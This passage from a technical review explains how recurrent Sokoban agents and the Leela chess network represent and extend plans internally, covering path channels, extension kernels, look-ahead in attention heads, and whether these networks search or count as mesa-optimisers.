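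Now suppose there is a wall on square 3. The output gate is strongly negative on walls, so when a route reaches the wall, the gate flips its sign and the layer's output there becomes negative. The extension kernels then copy this negative value from square to square, just as they copied the positive ones. If a negative value always overrides a positive one, and `x` marks a negative square, the corridor develops like this:

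```
square       0 1 2 3 4 5
start        > · · # · >
1 update     > > · # > >
2 updates    > > > x > >
3 updates    > > x x x >
4 updates    > x x x x x
5 updates    x x x x x x
```

After five updates the route is completely gone, and so is the network's basis for pushing the box right. The kernels that built the route also removed it, without a separate mechanism for backtracking.

### Pruning and competition

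Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20×20 level where a route had to grow backwards from the target. At a junction where it could continue straight or turn, the route went straight because the straight kernels have larger weights. It later turned at a wall and then ran into another wall. The activation at that square became strongly negative, and the negative value spread back along the route until the activity at the junction weakened. The other branch then became active and led to a correct solution.

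To check that the negative values caused the route to retreat, the researchers made the values around the second wall positive. The network's plan then went straight through the wall.

They also ran this test on 512 levels. They looked for squares where a planned move lost more than half its activation in one step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had turned negative. They then made the neighbour's activation positive. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They point out that negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as choosing between directions or avoiding deadlocks, which may explain the lower figure.

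However, the edit removed the negative value and also put a positive value next to the square in question, which the extension kernels would have used to support the planned move. Setting the neighbour to zero would be a fairer test. The researchers also selected cases that already looked like pruning, so the percentages don't show what share of all abandoned moves the mechanism explains.

A route may also disappear because another one replaces it. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so a small advantage for one direction soon grows. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. The long-term channels don't suppress one another this way, so the network can store a different move to make later on the same square.

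The researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes initially had similar activations. The kernels that keep a direction active are slightly stronger for "down", and within two steps the down-first route had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

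In the blocked corridor, winner-takes-all would complete the change of plan. Suppose the agent could also push the box down from square 0 and reach the target by a longer route. While "right" is strongly active at square 0, it suppresses "down". When the negative value from the wall arrives, it weakens "right", which stops suppressing "down", and the longer route can take over.

After each move, the network also has to remove that move's arrow from its square in the plan. The encoder's kernels detect the new positions of the agent and the box, and add values with the opposite sign to the plan's, which cancel the arrow.

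### Why a few kernels describe many steps

The forward kernel, the backward kernel and the rule for walls are enough to explain every square and every update in the corridor example, and they would also be enough for a corridor of sixty squares. The number of paths along which influence can travel multiplies with each update, but most of the paths in this example repeat the same few links.

Taufeeque and colleagues show the extension patterns mainly as averages over many kernels. When they display the individual kernels that connect the "box down" channels, the ideal pattern appears in many but is missing from most. Their account therefore describes what the kernels do together and may leave out much of what is in the individual kernels.

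#### Making the plans reach further

An explanation of this kind should predict where the network fails. The agent could not solve zig-zag levels of 16×16 or more, however long it was allowed to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found that, in the box-movement channels on a 40×40 level, activations faded as the route got longer, so the route could not grow beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, where it rarely needed longer connections.

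They multiplied the kernels that carry the recurrent layers' outputs forward by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level they had used to study pruning. A small change can have a large effect because it compounds from square to square. For example, if each square passes on 80% of its activation to the next, only about 11% remains after ten squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves about 66%.

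Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, and the activation would grow with distance instead of fading. The real network has gates that limit such growth, but the researchers did find that a factor of 1.4 caused problems. The plan got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer backtrack, and activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic. (The main text of the revised paper gives 1.4 as the successful factor, but its appendix agrees with the first version that 1.2 works and 1.4 gets stuck.)

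The success of this change is good evidence that fading activations caused the failures. It is weaker evidence for the details of the mechanism, because the researchers scaled all the kernels between recurrent outputs, not just those of the path channels. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, although one would expect it to be enough if these kernels alone extended the plan.

### The dispute over search

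Researchers largely agree that the Sokoban networks build routes from both ends and repair them, but they disagree on whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance between the plans their probes decoded and a parallel form of bidirectional search, though their evidence was qualitative. The extension kernels are a possible mechanism for this, but they were found in a different trained network.

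In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, though with low confidence. They found no sign that the network evaluates several plans and chooses the one with the highest value. Part of their evidence came from linear probes, which they trained on the activations at each square to predict the network's own estimate of future reward. The probes explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variation in that estimate, depending on the layer, but the researchers saw no pattern in which different squares gave the values of different plans.

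This was a weak test for search. The probes learned to predict a single estimate for the whole board, so every square had the same label, and training did not reward a probe for distinguishing one route from another. A network could also choose between routes using some quantity other than expected reward. The researchers acknowledged that the network might be searching in a way their tests had missed.

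The 2025 paper finds much more that looks like search. It compares the network with the four parts that a search algorithm needs:

| Part | In A* | In the Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| States | Complete positions of the game | Separate routes for each box, spread over the squares of the board |
| Transition model | The rules of the game | Extension kernels and stopping signals |
| Heuristic for what to explore next | Distance travelled plus an estimate of the distance left | A preference for straight lines, and other influences that are only partly understood |
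| Value for choosing a plan | Length of the finished path | Strength of the activations along the route |

The transition model is only partial. The extension kernels represent how a box moves from one square to the next, but the network never produces a complete future position that includes the agent and all four boxes.

There is also evidence that the network represents more than one route at a time. In the level with two equal routes, both were visible. The researchers' notes describe one channel that seems to mark all possible paths to targets and another that appears to contain alternative routes. Removing the second channel made some solutions slightly longer. These two interpretations are tentative, but they are evidence against the earlier view that the network only revises a single plan.

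#### Whether the activations are values

Taufeeque and colleagues call the path activations analogous to a value function because their strength determines which route the network keeps and obstacles weaken them. In a search algorithm, though, a value should reflect how good the outcome is, and the shorter of two workable routes is usually better because of the step penalty.

To test whether the network chooses on this basis, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to be complete. The network finished both, then kept the longer one. The end of the longer route was straight, so the stronger kernels completed it with higher activations. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one.

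The network therefore kept whichever route connected more strongly or sooner, regardless of which would earn more reward. In ordinary play this usually favours short routes, because routes grow one square at a time and short ones finish sooner. The agent behaves as if it valued short routes, even though the path channels don't represent length.

This is the best available evidence on whether the network searches, although it comes from a single level. The network generates several partial routes and rejects those that run into obstacles, which satisfies Bush and colleagues' looser standard of forming and evaluating plans. The stricter definition requires it to select the plan with the highest predicted value. The activations reflect whether a route is possible, but when two routes are possible, the choice depends on how they were built. It seems fair to say that the network searches for a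 workable route, but not necessarily the best one.

The two versions of the 2025 paper differ in emphasis. The first version's full title includes "learned search", a transition model and a value function. The revised title includes only path channels and plan-extension kernels, but the revised text describes the kernels as part of a transition model. The main mechanisms are the same in both versions, so the change looks like a more cautious description of the same findings.

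### The mesa-optimiser claim

Taufeeque and colleagues still claim in the revised version that the network is a mesa-optimiser, by which they mean an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Other researchers had already argued that some networks resembling language models qualify because they perform a kind of linear regression on their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider this hardly agentic. They present the Sokoban network as the first clear agentic example, citing its planning process and learned value function.

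The claim is reasonable by their own description, because the network works out routes to the targets before it acts. Hubinger and colleagues' original 2019 definition is stricter. It requires a system to search internally through a set of options, such as plans, for those that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents.

The network meets the first half of this definition fairly well, since it builds and rejects partial routes. The second half is more doubtful, because an objective would have to be something the network builds routes in order to achieve. The network represents where the targets are, but that is only a fact about the board. The strength of a route is a better candidate, because it determines which route the network keeps. But strength also depends on whether the route is straight and which end reached the other first, which are side effects of how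 the network builds routes.

The researchers see the missing step penalty as a harmless case of a learned value function that differs from the training reward. One could also conclude that the network has no separate value function to compare with the reward. The preference for short routes is built into how the kernels work, and the preference for reaching targets may be too, because the encoder starts routes at the targets. Such a network could be very good at reaching targets without representing reaching them as a goal.

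This distinction matters because the work was motivated by the hope of finding a network's goal and correcting it. If the goal is a distinct part of the network, an experimenter should be able to redirect the same planning machinery by changing that part. For example, one might try to make the agent push boxes to the corners of the board by editing only what the network treats as a destination. If this worked on new levels, and the routes still avoided walls and took account of the other boxes, it would show that the destination can be separated from the planning. It would not show that the network scores its plans against an explicit objective, which the original definition also requires.

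### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. They can't yet explain how the agent decides which box to push next. It sometimes pushes one box for a few steps, switches to another and then returns to the first, which reduces the distance it has to walk. The researchers found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the network's plan for no apparent reason. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets when these are within 10 to 15 squares of each other, but they don't know what guides this growth.

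These gaps concern some of the hardest parts of Sokoban. Finding a clear path for a single box is relatively easy, but the order in which the boxes are moved often determines whether a level can be solved. The agent solves most medium levels, so it must handle the order somehow, but the known mechanisms don't explain how. The unlabelled channels may be involved. The paper describes them in one place as not very useful, but elsewhere as sometimes important, and adds that the network appears to use them on harder levels.

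Nobody has shown that the known mechanisms are enough to play the game. A strong test would be to write a program with only these mechanisms and see whether it produces the same plans as the network. The researchers report that they tried to code the network's causal structure explicitly, but this did not work well. Pruning and automated circuit discovery, two automated methods for finding the important parts of a network, also gave poor results. The account therefore depends heavily on people inspecting channels and kernels by hand, which was feasible for 96 channels but would take far longer for a large network.

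The detailed analysis also covers only one trained network. In the first version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues were fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban would learn the same algorithm, but had not tested this. The revised version reproduces the key findings in four more networks trained from different random seeds, so path channels and extension kernels are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, all five networks share the same architecture, and its 3×3 convolutions may strongly favour plans that grow from square to square.

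## The same tests on other agents and other games

The DRC's plan of arrows on squares closely fits its design, because its layers preserve the board's layout and its memory lets it build a route over time. An agent built differently might plan in another way or not at all, and probes for arrows on squares might miss a different kind of plan. Researchers have therefore repeated parts of the Sokoban work on agents that lack some of these properties.

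### Sokoban agents with other architectures

Bush and colleagues trained two more DRCs that also perform nine layer updates per action. DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once. They trained both for 100 million steps, less than half as long as the main agent.

DRC(1,9) solves 84.9% of unseen levels. As in DRC(3,3), linear probes predict future directions much better from the network's activations than from the observation, and reading the neighbouring squares adds little. The predictions also become more accurate from tick to tick when the agent has to stand still for five steps, but those steps let it solve only an extra 0.8% of the medium levels. A decoded plan can become a better forecast of the agent's moves while the agent hardly plays any better. DRC(9,1) also solves more medium levels after thinking steps, and Bush and colleagues conclude that both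 agents plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined a much weaker related network, DRC(1,1), which updates one layer once per action. Their probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels. It predicted the next few pushes well but did worse than the DRC(3,3) probe on distant ones. The decoded routes grew longer during thinking steps, as in the larger network, but the overall F1 score was about 60%, compared with 84% for DRC(3,3). If routes grow by roughly a square per update, a network with one update per action instead of nine should have shorter plans.

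The ResNet is a more informative comparison because it has no memory. It computes each move from the current board in a single pass through nine blocks of convolutional layers. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the box-direction probe on the activations from all nine blocks. The probe reached an F1 score of 84.5% and predicted moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. Probes trained on one layer at a time improved over the first four layers, reaching 63.9%, so the network seems to build up its predictions from layer to layer, much as the DRC does from tick to tick. The predictions did not improve over successive steps of the game, as expected for a network without memory.

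The score is close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3), but the ResNet was tested on medium levels instead of hard ones, and its probe read 1,024 numbers per square instead of 192, so the probe could compute more of the answer itself. Probing all the layers gave 84.5%, compared with 63.9% for a single layer. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this is because different layers hold different parts of the plan, but a larger probe may simply be better at combining partial clues.

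The probe results still help explain why a DRC and a ResNet that do equally well on easy Sokoban levels also do about equally well on harder ones, which would be strange if only the DRC planned. The results suggest that the ResNet works out long routes too, within a single forward pass.

The ResNet can't hold a causally represented plan in the full sense, because an edit to its activations disappears when the next observation arrives and can affect later actions only by changing the current one. An experimenter could repeat the edit at every step, but this would test whether the route influences each move separately, not whether the agent is carrying out an earlier decision. Taufeeque and colleagues say their finding of a causally represented plan extends to both DRC(1,1) and the ResNet, but for these two networks they report only what probes can predict.

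Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a small maze game. All of these agents are convolutional networks playing on grids, so each square of the game has its own activations. Bush and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

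Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value output, which estimates the result of the game. Even without the search, the policy output plays far better than most amateurs. The search looks ahead by design, so the network must have learned any look-ahead that remains when the search is removed.

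Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, were the first to look for learned look-ahead in Leela. The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as DRC(3,3). Each of the 64 squares has its own activations, as each token does in a language model. The network has no recurrence and no convolutions, and any square can receive information from any other within one layer.

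Leela's policy was also trained differently from the Sokoban agents. They learned only from rewards, while Leela's policy learned to imitate the results of a tree search guided by an earlier network. Every training example therefore contained the outcome of looking ahead. Training on these examples strongly pushed the network to predict what a search would find, though not necessarily to find it in the same way.

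#### Choosing the puzzles

Many chess positions have an obvious best move, and a network could find it without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning line of play. A "move" here means one player's turn, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

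- A much smaller chess network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of them at least 50% when it reached that position.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which makes the line fairly forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, where a pawn captures it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Sacrifices like this are common in the set. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the solver has just moved, compared with 47% of the original collection. The results therefore apply to a particular kind of position, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

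#### The square of a move not yet played

If the network looks ahead in this puzzle, it should represent something about the rook's arrival on h4 before it moves the knight. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. Patching needs a second position, so they tried small changes to the board, such as adding or removing a pawn. They chose a change that ruined the winning move by Leela's evaluation but barely affected the small network, so that the difference between the positions would depend on something a simple heuristic would miss.

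They then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

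The important square also changed with depth in the network. In early layers it was the square that differed between the two boards, in middle layers the third move's destination, and in late layers the first move's destination. Information thus seems to pass from a later move to an earlier one, as it does in Sokoban when a blocked route retreats towards a box.

#### Following the information

In a chess transformer, attention heads carry information between squares. Each head has a 64×64 table of weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other. L12H12, a head in the twelfth layer, often had a large weight for passing information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. This weight was the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8% of puzzles.

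Setting this one weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a striking effect for a single weight, but it also means that the network did not need this link in most puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together generally had a smaller effect. It had a larger effect in the minority of puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square.

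Another experiment tested whether the network represents the consequences of the third move. Some of Leela's heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between, and Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's destination square, except to the square where the rook currently stood. This reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect.

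This result is harder to explain by pattern recognition than the patching results are. Patching h4 could matter even without look-ahead, since a network might store h4 as a weak square simply because such squares often accompany good sacrifices. But in the example the rook has not yet reached h4. If information about what a rook would attack from there affects the first move, the network must be using information about a position that has not occurred yet.

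#### Reading off the third move

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move would end. They modelled it on L12H12. For each square y, it computes a score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1),

where h_y is the list of activations at that square, h_1 is the list at the first move's destination, and U and V are matrices learned by the probe. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

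This control matters because the probe has about 49,000 weights, far more than the smallest Sokoban probes. But it doesn't show how well the probe would do on a trained network without look-ahead, since any strong chess network represents many facts about threats and weak squares. Running the same kind of probe on the small network that fails these puzzles would help answer that.

Leela's policy chooses only one move from each position, so none of this shows that it commits to a sequence. The third move matters only through its effect on the first, and the network works out its move afresh at each new position, like the ResNet. Jenner and colleagues therefore claim that the network looks ahead along a single line, and leave open whether it compares several lines, which would be closer to search.

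### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth turns. Probes predicted a move's destination less accurately the further ahead the move was. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, but above that of a probe on a random network. Cruz describes this move as close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

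How much a later move mattered depended heavily on the pattern of the exchange. Take any three consecutive moves that begin and end with the solver:

| Pattern | Effect of patching the last destination |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the solver then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| All three moves go to different squares | Moderate |
| The opponent moves elsewhere, and the solver captures on that square | Weak |

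The same ranking appeared whether the three moves came at the start of the line or later in it. Head L12H12 also followed this ranking, and it carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network uses a general mechanism for different future times rather than learning each distance separately. The Sokoban network reuses its plan-extension kernels in a similar way.

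However, the mechanism varies with the type of line. L12H12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more active in long lines that did not. This looks more like a set of specialised routines that all use information about future moves than a single procedure that simulates every line.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. In each puzzle, the first and third moves of the two lines went to four different squares. Patching the third move of line B often made the network more likely to begin line A, and vice versa. In puzzles where both lines matched the pattern that L12H12 responds to most, the head carried information backward along each line separately.

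The network evidently represents both lines at once, which the early Sokoban probes did not show for the DRC. But the shift in probability doesn't prove that it compares them. The two first moves share nearly all the probability, so anything that lowers B's probability will raise A's, even if the network calculates the support for each move independently. The final step then picks the move with the most support. Whether that counts as search depends on whether the support reflects how good each line's outcome would be or merely how familiar the pattern is. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

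### When look-ahead works but loses

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, because without a correct answer they would not have known which line to look for. Their results therefore couldn't show how often the network looks ahead successfully but plays a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for these cases in the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

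They used a version of the *logit lens*, a technique that reads an answer from the middle of a network. To find the top move after a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the policy output. This turns each layer into a separate chess player. In a tournament between these players, the one from layer 5 had a rating of 993 on Elo, the standard scale of chess strength. The one from layer 11 had 1,117, and the complete network had 2,268. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so most of the network's strength appears in the last three.

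In many puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the complete network did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They applied the earlier difficulty filters and found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required Leela to find the rest of the solution when given the correct first move.

#### Testing the look-ahead

A middle layer could choose the right move by luck. Puzzle solutions are often checks or captures, and some of Leela's layers favour such moves anyway. With 15 chances to be right, a few correct answers would mean little. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles:

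- **Patching.** The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, although the effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles.
- **Cutting the link in L12H12.** This again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of them, the single link mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights together.
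- **Probing.** A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the difference may lie in the positions themselves.

The look-ahead mechanism clearly still operates in these positions, but it is less clear that it produced the middle layers' correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues cut the link in L12H12 on puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the second-last layer ranked the correct move first. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of them. In the other 70%, either another route carried the information or the move ranked first for simpler reasons.

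#### What overrides it

The correct move in a forgotten puzzle usually looks dangerous, because the solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value output gives a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's top move. In 63.4%, the correct move is still ranked first after the last attention step and loses that rank only in the final feed-forward step.

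Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, that score properties of a position such as the safety of the king. For each layer they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) × (c after m − c before m),

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, c is the property's score, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose a layer gives 75% to a move that makes the king safer by 20 points and 25% to one that makes it less safe by 40. Then Δc is 15 − 10 = 5, a slight preference for safety. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent, while later layers gave more weight to protecting their own side.

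They then edited the activations to weaken this preference. The most effective edit reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the last layer, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the unedited one had failed, and failed 129 that the unedited one had solved. Random edits of the same size helped much less.

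These figures support the claim that caution causes many of the failures, but they don't show that the edit only lets the network play solutions it had already found. The edited network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves by design, so making the network bolder should help whether or not it has looked ahead. A useful test would add positions where a sacrifice looks tempting but fails. If the edited network played only the sound sacrifices, look-ahead would have to be guiding its choices.

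Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training would have favored the cautious move, by running the search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The error therefore comes from the network itself, probably because caution is right in most ordinary games. Removing the last layer doesn't solve the problem either, since the network's tournament rating without it was only 1,670.

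#### Influence and control

Cutting the link in L12H12 shows that a mechanism can have a causal effect on the network's output without determining which move it plays. In one forgotten puzzle, the edit reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead clearly influenced the output, and its log-odds effect was as large as many in the solved puzzles, but the network would not have played the correct move even with the link intact.

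Finding a mechanism and showing that it affects the output therefore doesn't establish that it determines the agent's choice. An experimenter also has to measure how often it changes the chosen move, and to include cases where the agent fails. The Sokoban experiments partly meet the first requirement, because they counted changed actions instead of changed probabilities, but they provide less evidence about failures. The DRC may sometimes find a good move and then discard it, since thinking steps made it fail some levels that it had solved without them. Researchers could test this by running its final block after every tick and checking whether a good first push appears and then disappears, and whether the decoded route changes with it.

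### What the evidence has in common

| Agent | Architecture | Did researchers choose the concepts first? | Causal test | Reach of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), Sokoban | Recurrent and convolutional | Yes for probes; no for channels, which they labelled after watching them | Edits to routes, channels and kernels | About 50 steps |
| DRC(1,1), Sokoban | The same, with one update per action | Yes | None beyond thinking steps | Mostly the next few pushes |
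| ResNet, Sokoban | Convolutional, no memory | Yes | None by Taufeeque and colleagues | About 50 steps, from probes only |
| Leela, chess | Transformer, no memory | Yes, the destinations of moves | Patching squares and cutting attention links | Third move clearly, fifth in some patterns, seventh weakly |

The numbers in the last column can't be compared directly. Fifty steps in Sokoban include long walks with no real choices, and no opponent interferes. In a seven-move chess line, every other move is the opponent's, and one different reply can make the rest of the line irrelevant.

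A network evidently needs neither recurrence nor convolutions to represent future moves. But every network in the table has separate activations for each square of its board. In nearly every case, the researchers guessed that a future move would be stored in the activations for the square where it happens, and this guess worked each time. Networks without this layout may also represent future moves, but in places where researchers don't know to look.

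### Networks without a map of the board

Many agents have no such layout. Their recurrent state is a plain list of numbers, and they see only part of their surroundings. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2025) studied such agents in ForageWorld, a large simulated landscape with predators and scattered patches of food that run out. The agents are model-free, but the researchers found structured behaviour that resembled planning. They combined methods from the study of animal behaviour with analysis of the network's activity, and attribute the behaviour to the network's recurrent dynamics.

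Probing evidence is harder to interpret when the agent sees only part of its environment. An observation-only baseline is fair in Sokoban, where the agent sees the whole board. In a foraging task, a probe on the recurrent state would beat that baseline even if the agent had no plan, because the state also contains memories of food that is now out of sight. An agent that always walks to the nearest remembered patch would have predictable future positions, although it never compared two routes. A fair baseline would also need the agent's history, including its recent path and the patches it has seen. A causal test could then change the memory of one distant patch and check whether the agent alters its route before reaching that patch.

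*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theory instead of a trained agent. It proposes a network called the *spacetime attractor*, in which separate populations of units represent different future times. One population might represent the agent's location one step from now, and the next its location two steps from now. The connections between populations encode which locations are adjacent. The network's activity settles into a pattern that represents a path to reward, with each location reachable from the one before.

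The researchers then trained ordinary recurrent networks by gradient descent on tasks that require this kind of planning. They report that the trained networks arrived at the same solution in their representations, dynamics and connections. A planner can therefore emerge without a built-in map, at least when the training tasks require planning. But the researchers knew from the theory what to look for, so this is another case of starting with concepts and then testing for them.

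The spacetime attractor also stores its plan in nearly the opposite way from the DRC. It records where the agent will be at each future time, whereas the DRC's arrows leave the order of events rather vague. So probes for a particular future step, which revealed little in the DRC, should work well on a spacetime attractor.
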